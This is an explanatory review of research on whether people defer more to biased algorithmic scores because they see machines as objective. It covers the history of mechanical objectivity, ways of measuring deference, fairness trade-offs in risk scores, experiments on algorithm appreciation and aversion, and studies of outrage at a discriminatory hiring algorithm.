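# How the appearance of machine objectivity changes human deference to biased outputs

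## What objectivity, bias and deference mean here, and how they are measured

Courts, hospitals, employers and government agencies use computer systems to score people, for example by estimating the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, that a scan shows cancer, or that an applicant will do well in a job. In most of these settings a person still makes the decision and can reject the score, which should provide a check on the system's mistakes. Critics doubt that this check works. They argue that people think of calculations as neutral, and so accept from a computer a prejudiced judgement that they would question from a colleague. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil told the interviewer John Light that she wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* mainly to stop people from "blindly trusting algorithms" and assuming that they are fair and objective.

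That fear combines four claims:

1. People see machines as more objective than people.
2. This belief makes them defer more to a machine than they would to a person.
3. The machine's output is biased.
4. The overseer, meaning the person whose job is to check the output and who can reject it, therefore fails to correct the bias.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A judge may regard a score as perfectly neutral but ignore it because she thinks it is irrelevant to the defendant in front of her. Or she may follow it closely because her court is busy, without having any opinion about its neutrality. The score may be fair, or less unfair than the decisions she would make without it. And an overseer who usually defers may still catch the worst errors.

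### Objectivity before computers

Perceived objectivity is the belief that a source judges by facts and rules, without personal opinion or prejudice. People credited machines with this quality long before computing. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) examines scientific atlases, the illustrated reference works that taught anatomists and botanists what a typical specimen looks like. Early atlas makers took pride in choosing, and often idealising, what they drew. In the later nineteenth century, scientists came to see such choices as a temptation to tamper with the facts, and they turned to photographs and self-recording instruments. Daston and Galison call this new ideal mechanical objectivity. Machines could not favour a theory or exercise judgement, and scientists who distrusted their own self-discipline welcomed what Daston and Galison call this "freedom from will".

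A source can seem objective without seeming especially accurate, and vice versa. The early atlas makers were almost fanatical about accuracy, and they thought expert judgement was the way to achieve it. The photograph became the emblem of objectivity because no human hand seemed to intervene, even though many paintings resembled their subjects better than early photographs did, if only because they had colour.

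Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restated the argument of his book *Trust in Numbers* that professions and agencies seek objectivity in this sense, by adopting impersonal rules, when outsiders distrust their judgement. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which for years planned dams and canals under friendly congressional committees that seldom examined its calculations. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways then sent representatives to attack the Corps's figures in public hearings, and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, reached contradictory figures for the same river in California. The Corps had to spell out its methods, and the government moved towards uniform rules. This left the engineers with less discretion but with figures they could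 defend. Porter sees this reliance on calculation as a sign of weakness, since officials whom the public trusts can simply use their judgement.

The officials in this story need not believe that their own numbers are objective, as long as their critics do. The modern term "math washing", which critics use for making a contested decision look like a calculation, has the same ambiguity. As Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) describe the criticism in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, it covers both officials who want a "more objective" basis for deciding and officials who want to escape responsibility for a hard choice. Only the first group needs to hold the belief that the four-step claim requires.

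### Other reasons to follow a machine

Apart from perceived objectivity, the most obvious explanation for deference to a machine is a belief that it is accurate. Someone who thinks a tool is right more often than she is has good reason to follow it, even if she suspects its advice is somewhat prejudiced. Researchers can partly address this by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) did in *Algorithm appreciation*. People show algorithm appreciation if they give the advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm aversion if they give it less. Because the advice is identical, its real quality cannot explain the difference. But the label may still make people think the advice is more accurate, less prejudiced, or both, and a change in their answers does not show which. To isolate perceived objectivity,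 researchers have to measure or vary the two beliefs separately.

People may also follow a machine to save effort. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. In each round the experts judged half of the images under time pressure, and they relied on the AI more when time was short. The AI was no more neutral in those trials, so time pressure is the better explanation for the extra reliance.

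Protection from blame is the cover that following a recommendation gives a decision maker if the decision turns out badly. Ozer and colleagues quote a scenario from the legal scholar Harry Surden, in which a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant commits a crime. Because the score is on record as a warning she rejected, following it would have been safer for her, whatever she thought of it.

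Ozer and colleagues tested whether such cover exists and found none in either of two studies. Their American survey respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. The judge either decided alone, agreed with an algorithm that recommended probation, or disagreed with one that recommended prison. In the first study, respondents blamed the judge slightly more when an algorithm was involved than when the judge decided alone, by about 9% of the scale if the judge agreed with it and about 6% if the judge disagreed. The second study, with 1,423 respondents, found differences in the same direction that were too small to be statistically significant.

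That result weakens the claim that the public rewards deference, but it does little to rule out the motive for deferring. A real judge may worry more about a newspaper, a superior or an election opponent than about the average survey respondent. Her behaviour also depends on how much protection from blame she expects, which may be more than she would get.

### Measuring deference

Deference means moving one's decision towards a source's output because the source gave it. For numerical judgements, researchers commonly ask for a first estimate, show the advice, and ask for a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance that the person travels:

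weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a tool puts a defendant's chance of missing court at 70%. One officer starts at 40% and ends at 64%, moving 24 of the 30 points toward the tool's estimate, a weight of 0.8. Another starts at 63% and also ends at 64%, moving 1 of 7 points, a weight of about 0.14. Both end equally close to the tool's estimate, but the first officer moved much further to get there. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), an experimental paper on how people use predictive models, adopts this measure partly because people can arrive at a final answer near the model's in such different ways.

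A high weight is not in itself a mistake. Logg and colleagues note that to be accurate, a person should generally average her own estimate with advice from one randomly chosen person, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward the advice.

The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It gives a negative value when a person moves away from the advice and a value above 1 when she overshoots it. Many researchers replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can distort the average. Negative values need particular care in studies of biased tools, because a person who thinks a tool is biased may deliberately correct in the opposite direction, and setting her score to 0 makes her look indifferent to the advice.

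Almost any number, even an irrelevant one, can pull a later estimate toward it, an effect called anchoring. A weight above zero may therefore reflect anchoring rather than the machine's reputation. Comparing responses to the same number under two different labels helps, because the number is present in both cases.

Many real decisions are yes or no, such as whether to detain a defendant. For these, the usual statistic is the override rate, the share of decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation. If judges depart from it in 30 cases out of 100, the override rate is 30% and the agreement rate is 70%. Judges and tools often look at the same facts and would agree anyway, so the agreement rate is not a measure of deference.

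Take two invented courts with 100 comparable cases each:

| | Agreement when judges cannot see the recommendation | Agreement when they can | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North court | 85 | 88 | +3 |
| South court | 50 | 80 | +30 |

The north court has the higher agreement rate and the lower override rate, yet the recommendation changed far more decisions in the south. Even that change is a net figure, because some judges may switch towards the tool while others switch away from it. Recording each judge's decision before the advice appears would show both kinds of switch. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), an experiment with yes-or-no decisions, recorded participants' first choices and showed advice only when it contradicted them, after a trial run in which none of ten students changed a decision that the advice confirmed.

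Courts rarely record such first decisions, so researchers need a comparison group. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, separates a tool's accuracy from its effect on the judge. Measuring that effect requires comparing decisions made with and without the tool. The review reports that in the first randomised field trial of a court risk tool, judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and their rates of wrong decisions about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from those in the comparison group.

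Over-reliance is a narrower term than deference. It means following a wrong output when one would have decided better alone, so measuring it requires the person's unaided judgement, the advice and the correct answer. Suppose a doctor judges 200 scans and then sees a tool's answers. The tool is wrong on 20 scans, and she had judged 15 of those correctly. If she switches to the tool's wrong answer on 3 of the 15, her over-reliance rate is 20% of the scans where over-reliance was possible, but only 1.5% of all scans. Published rates are therefore hard to compare unless the denominator is known.

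A related concept is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking enough other evidence. Researchers often infer it from the same switches from right to wrong answers. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts dropped a correct first estimate to follow wrong AI guidance, and put the rate at about 7%. Some of those reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since experts do not always give the same answer when they repeat a task two weeks later. The AI also improved the experts' performance overall, so people can over-rely on AI in some cases and still make better decisions on average.

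### What makes a score biased

A risk assessment tool is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into a score for the chance of a future event, such as a new arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most of these tools use older statistical methods, with inputs such as age, criminal history and pending charges. The formula produces a probability, and someone must decide how high it has to be to count as "high risk". Lowering that threshold identifies more of the people who would be arrested again, but it also flags more people who would not. Calculation alone can't settle whether it is worse to miss someone or to flag someone wrongly, so even the most mechanical score involves a value judgement.

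An output is biased, in the sense relevant to the four steps, if its errors or disadvantages fall systematically on one group. A formula can produce biased outputs without any record of group membership, because permitted inputs such as age may be distributed differently across groups. Some computer scientists nevertheless hold that algorithms cannot be biased because they are mathematics. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) sets out this argument and quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos, who described learning algorithms as "complex mathematical formulas that know nothing about race, gender or socioeconomic status". *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues the contrary and separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, though the location hardly matters to a defendant with a wrong score.

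"Errors or disadvantages" can be measured in several ways, and the measures can conflict. For example, a hypothetical tool sorts two groups of 1,000 defendants into high and low risk. The base rate, the share of each group that is arrested again, is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 750 people | 500 people |
| New arrests among them | 450 (60%) | 300 (60%) |
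| Low-risk label | 250 people | 500 people |
| New arrests among them | 50 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| False positive rate: high-risk label among people with no new arrest | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| False negative rate: low-risk label among people with a new arrest | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

In both groups, six in ten people labeled high-risk are arrested again, as are two in ten people labeled low-risk. Statisticians call such a score calibrated across groups. Yet among people who are not arrested again, members of group A are nearly twice as likely as members of group B to have been labeled high-risk.

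Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this result. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share of high-risk people who do have a new arrest (the positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this gives 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 0.60, and for group B 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.33. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, was about this conflict. Critics pointed to the unequal error rates, while defenders pointed out that a score meant the same thing in both groups. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

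Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores with any number of levels. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who go on to have the outcome, and the same equality for people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same conflict. It also complicates the fourth step of the critics' claim. An overseer who lowered group A's scores to equalize the false positive rates would make the labels mean different things in the two groups, so she would have corrected a bias by one measure and introduced one by another.

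None of these measures can detect a flaw in the outcome being predicted. Tools usually predict a new arrest or conviction because nobody has a full record of crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that recorded crime varies with local police resources. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. A tool could predict those arrests perfectly and still overstate how much crime the residents commit.

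### From a biased score to a biased decision

A biased score harms people only through what somebody does with it. The measure for this last link is

bias passed on = (gap between groups with the tool) − (gap between groups without it)

The gap may be a difference in detention rates, error rates or some other outcome, provided that the same measure is used on both sides of the comparison. Suppose that judges without a tool detain 40% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. They are then given a tool that recommends detaining 38% and 30%, a gap of 8 points. The tool is biased by this measure, but if the judges deferred to it in every case, the gap would narrow and the bias passed on would be −2 points.

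Now suppose the judges accept most of the tool's harsh recommendations for group A but override more of them for group B, and end up detaining 43% of group A and 29% of group B. The gap is 14 points and the bias passed on is +4, even though the tool's own gap was smaller than the judges' had been. This is selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes, including stereotypes. A single override rate for both groups would not show this pattern, and neither would an audit of the tool alone.

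## The same advice labelled as human or as machine

The second of the critics' four claims is that people defer more to a machine than to a person. Experiments test this by changing only the stated source of the advice. For decades, psychologists who studied prediction expected people to defer less to the machine.

### The expectation of distrust

Logg and colleagues trace that expectation to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who described in 1954 how experts mostly disbelieved evidence that a simple formula could predict better than they did. Similar anecdotes circulated for decades before anyone tested them, and the idea got its present name only from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm aversion*. Their participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and either their own or another participant's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use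 it, although it was more accurate on average than a single person, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes.

Logg and colleagues point out that this finding concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err. Participants in the same studies either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent before they had any information about its performance. Later writers often cited the finding as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

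The distinction matters for biased scores because a user has to notice errors before she can react to them. A judge who detains a defendant with a high score never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the tool overstates the risk posed by one group, she doesn't see its mistakes about the people she detains, so she has no reason to develop the distrust that Dietvorst and colleagues observed.

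### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues studied how people use advice before they have seen any errors. They generated the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers. Because an average is a simple algorithm, they could truthfully credit the same number either to people or to an algorithm. The table shows the average weight participants gave the advice in five of the experiments.

| Task | Participants | Stated human source | Weight, algorithm label | Weight, human label |
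|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in next week's chart | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much one stranger would like another as a date | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guess a person's weight, university sample | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| A visual estimate, with the sources described more fully | 671 | One person out of 314 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

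Participants moved further towards the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person, by an extra 10 to 16 percent of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. This happened even in the dating task, which the researchers chose as the most subjective one they could think of. They also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for research on judgement and decision making, to predict the dating result. On average, the academics expected participants to move 14 percentage points further with the human label, but participants moved about 12 points further with the algorithm label.

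Most of the weights are below one half, which means that participants in these experiments usually relied more on their own estimates than on the advice. In the last row, the algorithm label told them that the advice combined the estimates of 314 people, so they would have done best to adopt it outright. They moved only about a third of the way towards it. In the first experiment, more numerate participants gave the algorithm more weight, while numeracy made no significant difference to the weight given to human advice. This is evidence against the idea that algorithms impress mainly people who do not understand them.

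The advice was also good. It put the photographed person's weight at 163 pounds when the true weight was 164, so deferring to it made people more accurate. The advice labelled as human was attributed to ordinary participants, not experts. Logg and colleagues accept that people may prefer a human expert to an algorithm, and they cite a 2006 study in which people who imagined being patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. Courts and hospitals are closer to that case, because the alternative to a score there is usually the judgement of a trained colleague.

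### One's own judgement, expertise and difficulty

An overseer usually has to choose between a machine's judgement and her own. Logg and colleagues tested this with 403 people who had to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus for accuracy. Before making any estimate, each person chose whose answer would determine the bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. However, they had read that the algorithm was sophisticated and that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, a better introduction than the human estimates received.

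Expertise made a larger difference. In another experiment, 70 American national security professionals and 301 lay people guessed a person's weight and made three forecasts, about Tesla's car sales, sanctions after a cyber attack, and Brexit. The lay participants relied more on the same advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals heavily discounted advice whatever its label, which made their forecasts less accurate than the lay participants' when the advice was algorithmic. The two groups differed in much besides expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so the experiment cannot show that expertise caused the resistance. But the people who receive risk scores at work are mostly professionals too, so results from online volunteers may overstate how readily they defer.

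Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) examined task difficulty in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*. In three experiments with a total of 1,500 people, participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, then received advice attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, each person saw only one label, and the algorithm label raised the weight on advice by about 11 points for easy photographs and by a further 3.6 points for hard ones. In the second, each person saw both labels on different questions. The algorithm label's overall advantage shrank to about 7 points and came entirely from the hard photographs.

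Logg and colleagues found no link between how hard people said the weight-guessing task was and how far they followed the advice. Bogert and colleagues changed the difficulty themselves, which is a stronger test, and the extra effect on hard questions was nearly identical in all three experiments. The effect is small, though, and it has an ordinary explanation. People who find crowds hard to count may expect other people to struggle too, while assuming that software does not.

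The third experiment is the most relevant to faulty outputs because the advice was double the true number on half of the questions. Participants gave bad advice 11 points less weight than good advice when it was labelled as the crowd's, and over 14 points less when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise reported a harsher reaction to a machine's mistakes. But the extra penalty was smaller than the algorithm label's general advantage, so by these estimates bad advice still moved people slightly more when they thought an algorithm had produced it. People can also easily suspect a doubled count when the photograph is on the screen, but they have no such clue when a risk score is a few points too high for one group.

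Participants who received algorithmic advice also became more confident in their own first guesses as the first experiment went on, and spent less time on them. The two groups did not differ on the opening question, before any advice appeared. Bogert and colleagues did not set out to explain this, but it suggests that algorithmic advice can lead people to put less effort into their unaided judgements as well as give those judgements less weight later.

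### Whether objectivity is the reason

None of these experiments measured perceived objectivity, and some of their results suggest that people chose the algorithm because they thought it was more accurate. In the airline task, Logg and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in the accuracy of each estimate before they saw it. Confidence averaged 3.76 for the algorithm and 2.69 for the human estimates, and this difference is enough to explain the choice. The researchers also asked 226 people to define an algorithm. The most common type of answer (42%) described mathematics or equations, and the next most common described step-by-step procedures. None of the named categories concerned fairness or freedom from prejudice, although people had little reason to mention those when asked for a definition.

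Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, came closer to the question by varying how objective a task seemed. They called a task objective if it depends on quantifiable facts and subjective if it depends on opinion or intuition. Across four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000, people trusted and used algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. They were more willing to use an algorithm for a task when the researchers' description made it sound more objective. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, add that people credit algorithms with more cognitive than emotional ability, which would explain why the task's description matters.

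This supports only part of the critics' account, because Castelo and colleagues changed beliefs about the task, and the critics' claim is about the source of the advice. A person may think that predicting rearrest is a factual task suited to a formula, yet suspect that this particular formula treats some defendants unfairly. The finding does imply that presenting a contested decision as a measurement problem could increase reliance on an algorithm, which is close to what critics mean by math washing. The dating experiment by Logg and colleagues does not fit the theory well, since participants relied more on the advice labelled as an algorithm's even though the task was subjective. Perhaps they thought that predicting a stranger's rating had a right answer.

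In three studies with 1,107 people in total, Pethig and Kroenung directly tested the perceived objectivity of the source in a setting where people had reason to fear a prejudiced human. In the first, unemployed men and women could win a bonus if an evaluator rated their job prospects above those of another participant, and they chose whether the evaluator would be an algorithm or a person. Of the women, 66% chose the algorithm when the alternative was a man and 39% when it was a woman. In the second study, participants imagined applying for their dream job, and the figures for women were 46% and 25%. Men chose the algorithm somewhat more often when the alternative was a woman, but these differences were smaller and not statistically significant at the 5% level.

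The third study involved an imagined internal promotion, and here Pethig and Kroenung measured the suspected cause. Participants rated on an 11-point scale how far they expected the algorithm's judgement, and the human's, to be logical, rational and objective. Subtracting the second rating from the first gives what the researchers call relative algorithmic objectivity. Among women it averaged 0.60 when the human was a man and −0.27 when the human was a woman, so on average women thought the algorithm more objective than a male manager and slightly less objective than a female one. Each extra point on this measure went with a preference for the algorithm about a third of a point stronger on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two steps gives the part of the effect that runs through objectivity:

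0.87 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

The total effect of the manager's gender on women's preference was about 0.5 points, so on these figures perceived objectivity accounts for somewhat over half of it.

The statistical evidence for this is weak. The difference in relative objectivity had a p-value of 0.061, so a gap at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if gender made no difference. The researchers reported a 94% confidence interval for the combined effect instead of the usual 95%. In the second study, the planned analysis also showed no significant difference between the two groups of women (44% against 31%). The result became significant after the researchers recruited 200 more people, which they disclose.

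The measurement also has two problems. Participants rated objectivity after stating a preference, and may have adjusted their ratings to justify it. They also rated whether a judgement would be "reasonable and logical" and based on logical analysis, and someone could agree with both simply because she expects the algorithm to be good at the job. None of the four items on the scale mentions prejudice, so it does not cleanly separate perceived objectivity from perceived competence.

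Even so, a general belief that algorithms are accurate does not easily explain these choices, because the algorithm was the same in both conditions and only the gender of the human evaluator changed. The women seem to have chosen the evaluator they thought less likely to hold their gender against them. They also did not regard machines as objective in every comparison. Only 33% of all participants in the second study, men and women together, chose the algorithm. The participants were choosing who would judge them, whereas a manager deciding whether to accept a score about somebody else has less to fear from a prejudiced colleague.

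A finding from finance fits the same explanation. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 Americans saw predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, an AI system or both. Investors generally preferred the human analysts, but women responded more to the AI's forecasts than men did. *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?* (Dew, 2024) reports the suggestion that women did so partly because AI lacks the gender bias they meet in human advisers. This is an interpretation, and people with more knowledge of AI and Democratic Party supporters were also more responsive.

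The clearest evidence that people can believe in a machine's objectivity without trusting it more comes from an experiment on fact-checking, which McVerry (2026) describes in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*. A team led by researchers at Penn State showed 291 Americans news headlines in simulated social media posts, some fact-checked by an AI and others by people. Participants assumed that the AI was objective and accurate but also distrusted it for lacking human judgement, and overall they trusted the two sources equally. They rated AI higher for spotting suspicious wording and people higher for piecing evidence together.

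Mengqi Liao, the study's first author, argues that the two opposite stereotypes cancel out, and that this explains why experiments comparing only total trust keep producing contradictory results. If she is right, the first of the critics' claims can be true even if the second is false, and either stereotype could outweigh the other in another setting. For example, if a task seemed to need less human judgement, nothing would offset the belief in machine objectivity.

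### Preferring people and following both

People's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to their behaviour. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments at City, University of London, in which 138 and 578 people played an investment game for real money. Participants first rated their preference for an adviser from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). Then, in each of 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second, they chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a person, and chose again.

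In the first experiment, participants slightly preferred the human adviser, with an average preference score of 56.78. They gave advice an average weight of 0.43, with no difference between the two sources. The second experiment replicated these results. People with strong preferences did give more weight to the adviser they favoured, but for most participants the stated preference made little difference. In a conference abstract on the same work, Musso (2024) concludes that preferring an adviser and using its advice have different psychological causes.

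The project had apparently grown to about 1,250 participants by November 2026, according to a news report by Antipov (2026), *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). The Ukrainian news site Ракурс summarised the explanation as perceived usefulness outweighing dislike. In this account too, people follow a machine because they expect its advice to help, not because they see it as neutral.

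For an overseer of a biased tool, this result means that dislike of AI offers little protection, since people who say they would rather hear from a human still move about 40% of the way to the machine's number. A human adviser moved them just as far, so if the advice had been skewed, the participants would have absorbed about as much of the error from either source.

Other financial experiments have found that people give more weight to advice labelled as human. In one with 384 people, for a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Roberts found this effect only when the advice was to invest less than participants had planned. That limit came from a subgroup analysis, which is more likely to produce chance results, but it suggests that the content of advice can determine whether its source matters.

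Evidence from real customers also points this way. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied customers of a large European savings bank, who received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker working together. The banker's involvement made the advice more persuasive, which HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025) attributes to the comfort customers took from having a person in the loop. This is the reverse of the effect that worries critics, in which human prejudice gains authority by coming from a machine. A banker's involvement could presumably make a biased AI recommendation more persuasive too.

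### When the advice is skewed

Most label experiments use accurate advice or, like the third experiment of Bogert and colleagues, obviously wrong advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, that come closer to the critics' concern. The system in these experiments had a modest, consistent bias that it had learned from people.

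In the first step, people briefly saw an array of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They answered "more sad" about 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, classifying about 65% of the arrays as more sad. A new group of participants did the same task, but after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Over time their judgements became more biased towards sad, including the ones they made before seeing the network's answer on that trial.

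People who interacted with other people's answers in the same way did not show this growth. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot gave some participants the AI's answers labelled as a person's, and others human answers labelled as an AI's. They concluded that the AI had a greater effect both because its answers were more biased than a person's, which would have an effect under any label, and because participants changed their minds more readily when a partner they believed was an AI disagreed with them. Participants often underestimated how much the AI had influenced them.

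This is the best experimental support for the idea that a machine label helps a bias to spread. It is a limited test of perceived objectivity, though, because participants could equally have followed the AI more on a quick visual judgement because they believed that computers count and average better than people do. The bias was also a lean towards one answer, which didn't disadvantage any group of people. Another experiment in the series tested a social bias. Participants looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, in which white men were overrepresented, and were afterwards more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. This shows that a biased output can change a judgement about people, but no comparison group saw the same pictures with a human label, so we can't tell whether the machine's reputation was responsible.

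Glickman and Sharot also gave participants an accurate algorithm, and the participants' judgements improved. The same readiness to learn from a machine can therefore reduce or increase human bias, depending on the machine's output.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) studied advice deliberately biased in a seller's favour. Participants chose between investment providers, one of which was always cheaper, and earned more for choosing well. They decided alone or with help from an AI chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human financial adviser, and the advice was either correct or biased (University of Bayreuth, 2026). According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the experiment involved 3,700 people, and the share who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34% when a chatbot promoted the worse fund.

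Part of this study directly tests the effect of apparent neutrality. Some participants learned that the bank had a financial interest in their answer, and Evidence Investor reports that this made no difference. If they had followed the chatbot because they thought it had no stake in their answer, the disclosure should have weakened its influence. Either they relied on it for another reason, such as its apparent competence or the effort it saved them, or the disclosure didn't change their view of it. People may also object more to learning that a tool is unfair to a particular group than to learning of a conflict of interest.

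### Which differences hold up across studies

Results point in both directions, so pooling them is more informative than counting how many fall on each side. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people's reactions depend on whether they believe AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether they believe the task calls for attention to the individual. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw it as more capable and personal attention as unnecessary. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

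Appreciation was also stronger in experiments where each participant saw only one source than in those where participants saw both, and Bogert and colleagues' first two experiments differ in the same way. Appreciation was stronger in what people said than in what they did, but in the City St George's results people were more favourable to AI in their investments than in their stated preferences. The gap between attitude and behaviour therefore does not have a fixed direction.

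Perceived objectivity is not one of the two beliefs in this account, but it may still contribute, because someone who thinks a machine is free of prejudice has one more reason to call it capable. An analysis organised around capability cannot separate that reason from an expectation of accuracy. The second belief counts against the critics' fear in the cases that concern them most. People commonly want someone to consider their particular circumstances in sentencing, hiring and medical care, and the pooled evidence predicts that a machine label will on average make advice less welcome in those decisions.

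## How people judge discrimination by a hiring algorithm

An overseer can correct a biased score only if she recognises the bias, and she may be slower to recognise it if she thinks software cannot be prejudiced. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same discrimination to all participants and varying only whether a person or an algorithm was responsible. Their experiments measure how people judge bias, so a finding that people excuse an algorithm does not show that they would follow its biased recommendations. Other researchers have tested that with recruiters.

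These experiments are usually modelled on a real program that Amazon developed to screen job applications. It turned out to penalise résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon abandoned the program and says it never used it.

### Less prejudice and less outrage

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of this case. Most concern an invented technology company, AeonTech, that hires almost no women as software engineers. The problem arises in the first stage of selection, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm rates each application from one to five stars and systematically gives women fewer. Bias here means a gap in ratings, and the story doesn't include the applicants' qualifications. The table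 shows participants' average ratings from four of the studies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Participants analysed | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | 230 | 51 | 25 |
| Prejudice | 230 | 54 | 72 |
| Discrimination | 230 | 80 | 89 |
| Outrage at the discriminatory actions | 770 | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company, after learning of the discrimination | 458 | 65 | 60 (difference not significant) |
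| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 (all men) | 49 | 67 |

The objectivity rating combines three statements: that the algorithm or specialist was data-driven, relied on facts, and was unaffected by personal opinions. This is close to perceived objectivity as defined earlier, and the gap of 26 points is the largest in the table. But the algorithm scored only 51, about the middle of the scale. The gap is large because participants gave a man or woman who marked down female applicants a low score, about 25. Some of it may also be due to wording, since "data-driven" is close to a literal description of software.

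Participants also recognized the algorithm's discrimination, rating it 80 out of 100. The label only made it seem slightly less wrong. However, participants had read that the algorithm gave women lower ratings and that an audit had found gender discrimination, while a recruiter looking at a list of star ratings has no such audit.

Bigman and colleagues attribute the lower outrage to perceived prejudice, which they measured with statements such as that the algorithm or specialist "is sexist" or "dislikes women". In the study of outrage, participants rated the algorithm's prejudice 15.3 points lower than the specialist's, and each point of perceived prejudice went with about 0.85 points of outrage:

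15.3 × 0.85 ≈ 13

The actual gap in outrage was 12.3 points, so perceived prejudice statistically accounts for all of it. The researchers did not test objectivity in this way. It is a different belief, since someone may deny that a program dislikes women because programs don't dislike anything, without thinking that its ratings are impartial. Bigman and colleagues also mention that people may be less outraged because an algorithm is easier to correct than a person.

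The outrage result was not significant in the first sample of 240 people (p = 0.098), so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more and enlarged the sample to 804. Adding people and retesting makes a false positive more likely, but the final result was strong (p < 0.001), and five further studies, covering discrimination by gender, race and age, also found lower outrage at algorithms. The effect was smallest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, in the largest of those five, which had 1,503 British participants.

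### Whether perceived prejudice is the cause

A stronger test is to vary how prejudiced the algorithm seems and see whether outrage changes. In one study, some participants read that the algorithm came from a company run by men and known as a hostile workplace for women. Others read that it came from a company founded by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the algorithm came from the hostile company and 4.96 when it came from the egalitarian one. It averaged 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers and 5.85 when a human had discriminated.

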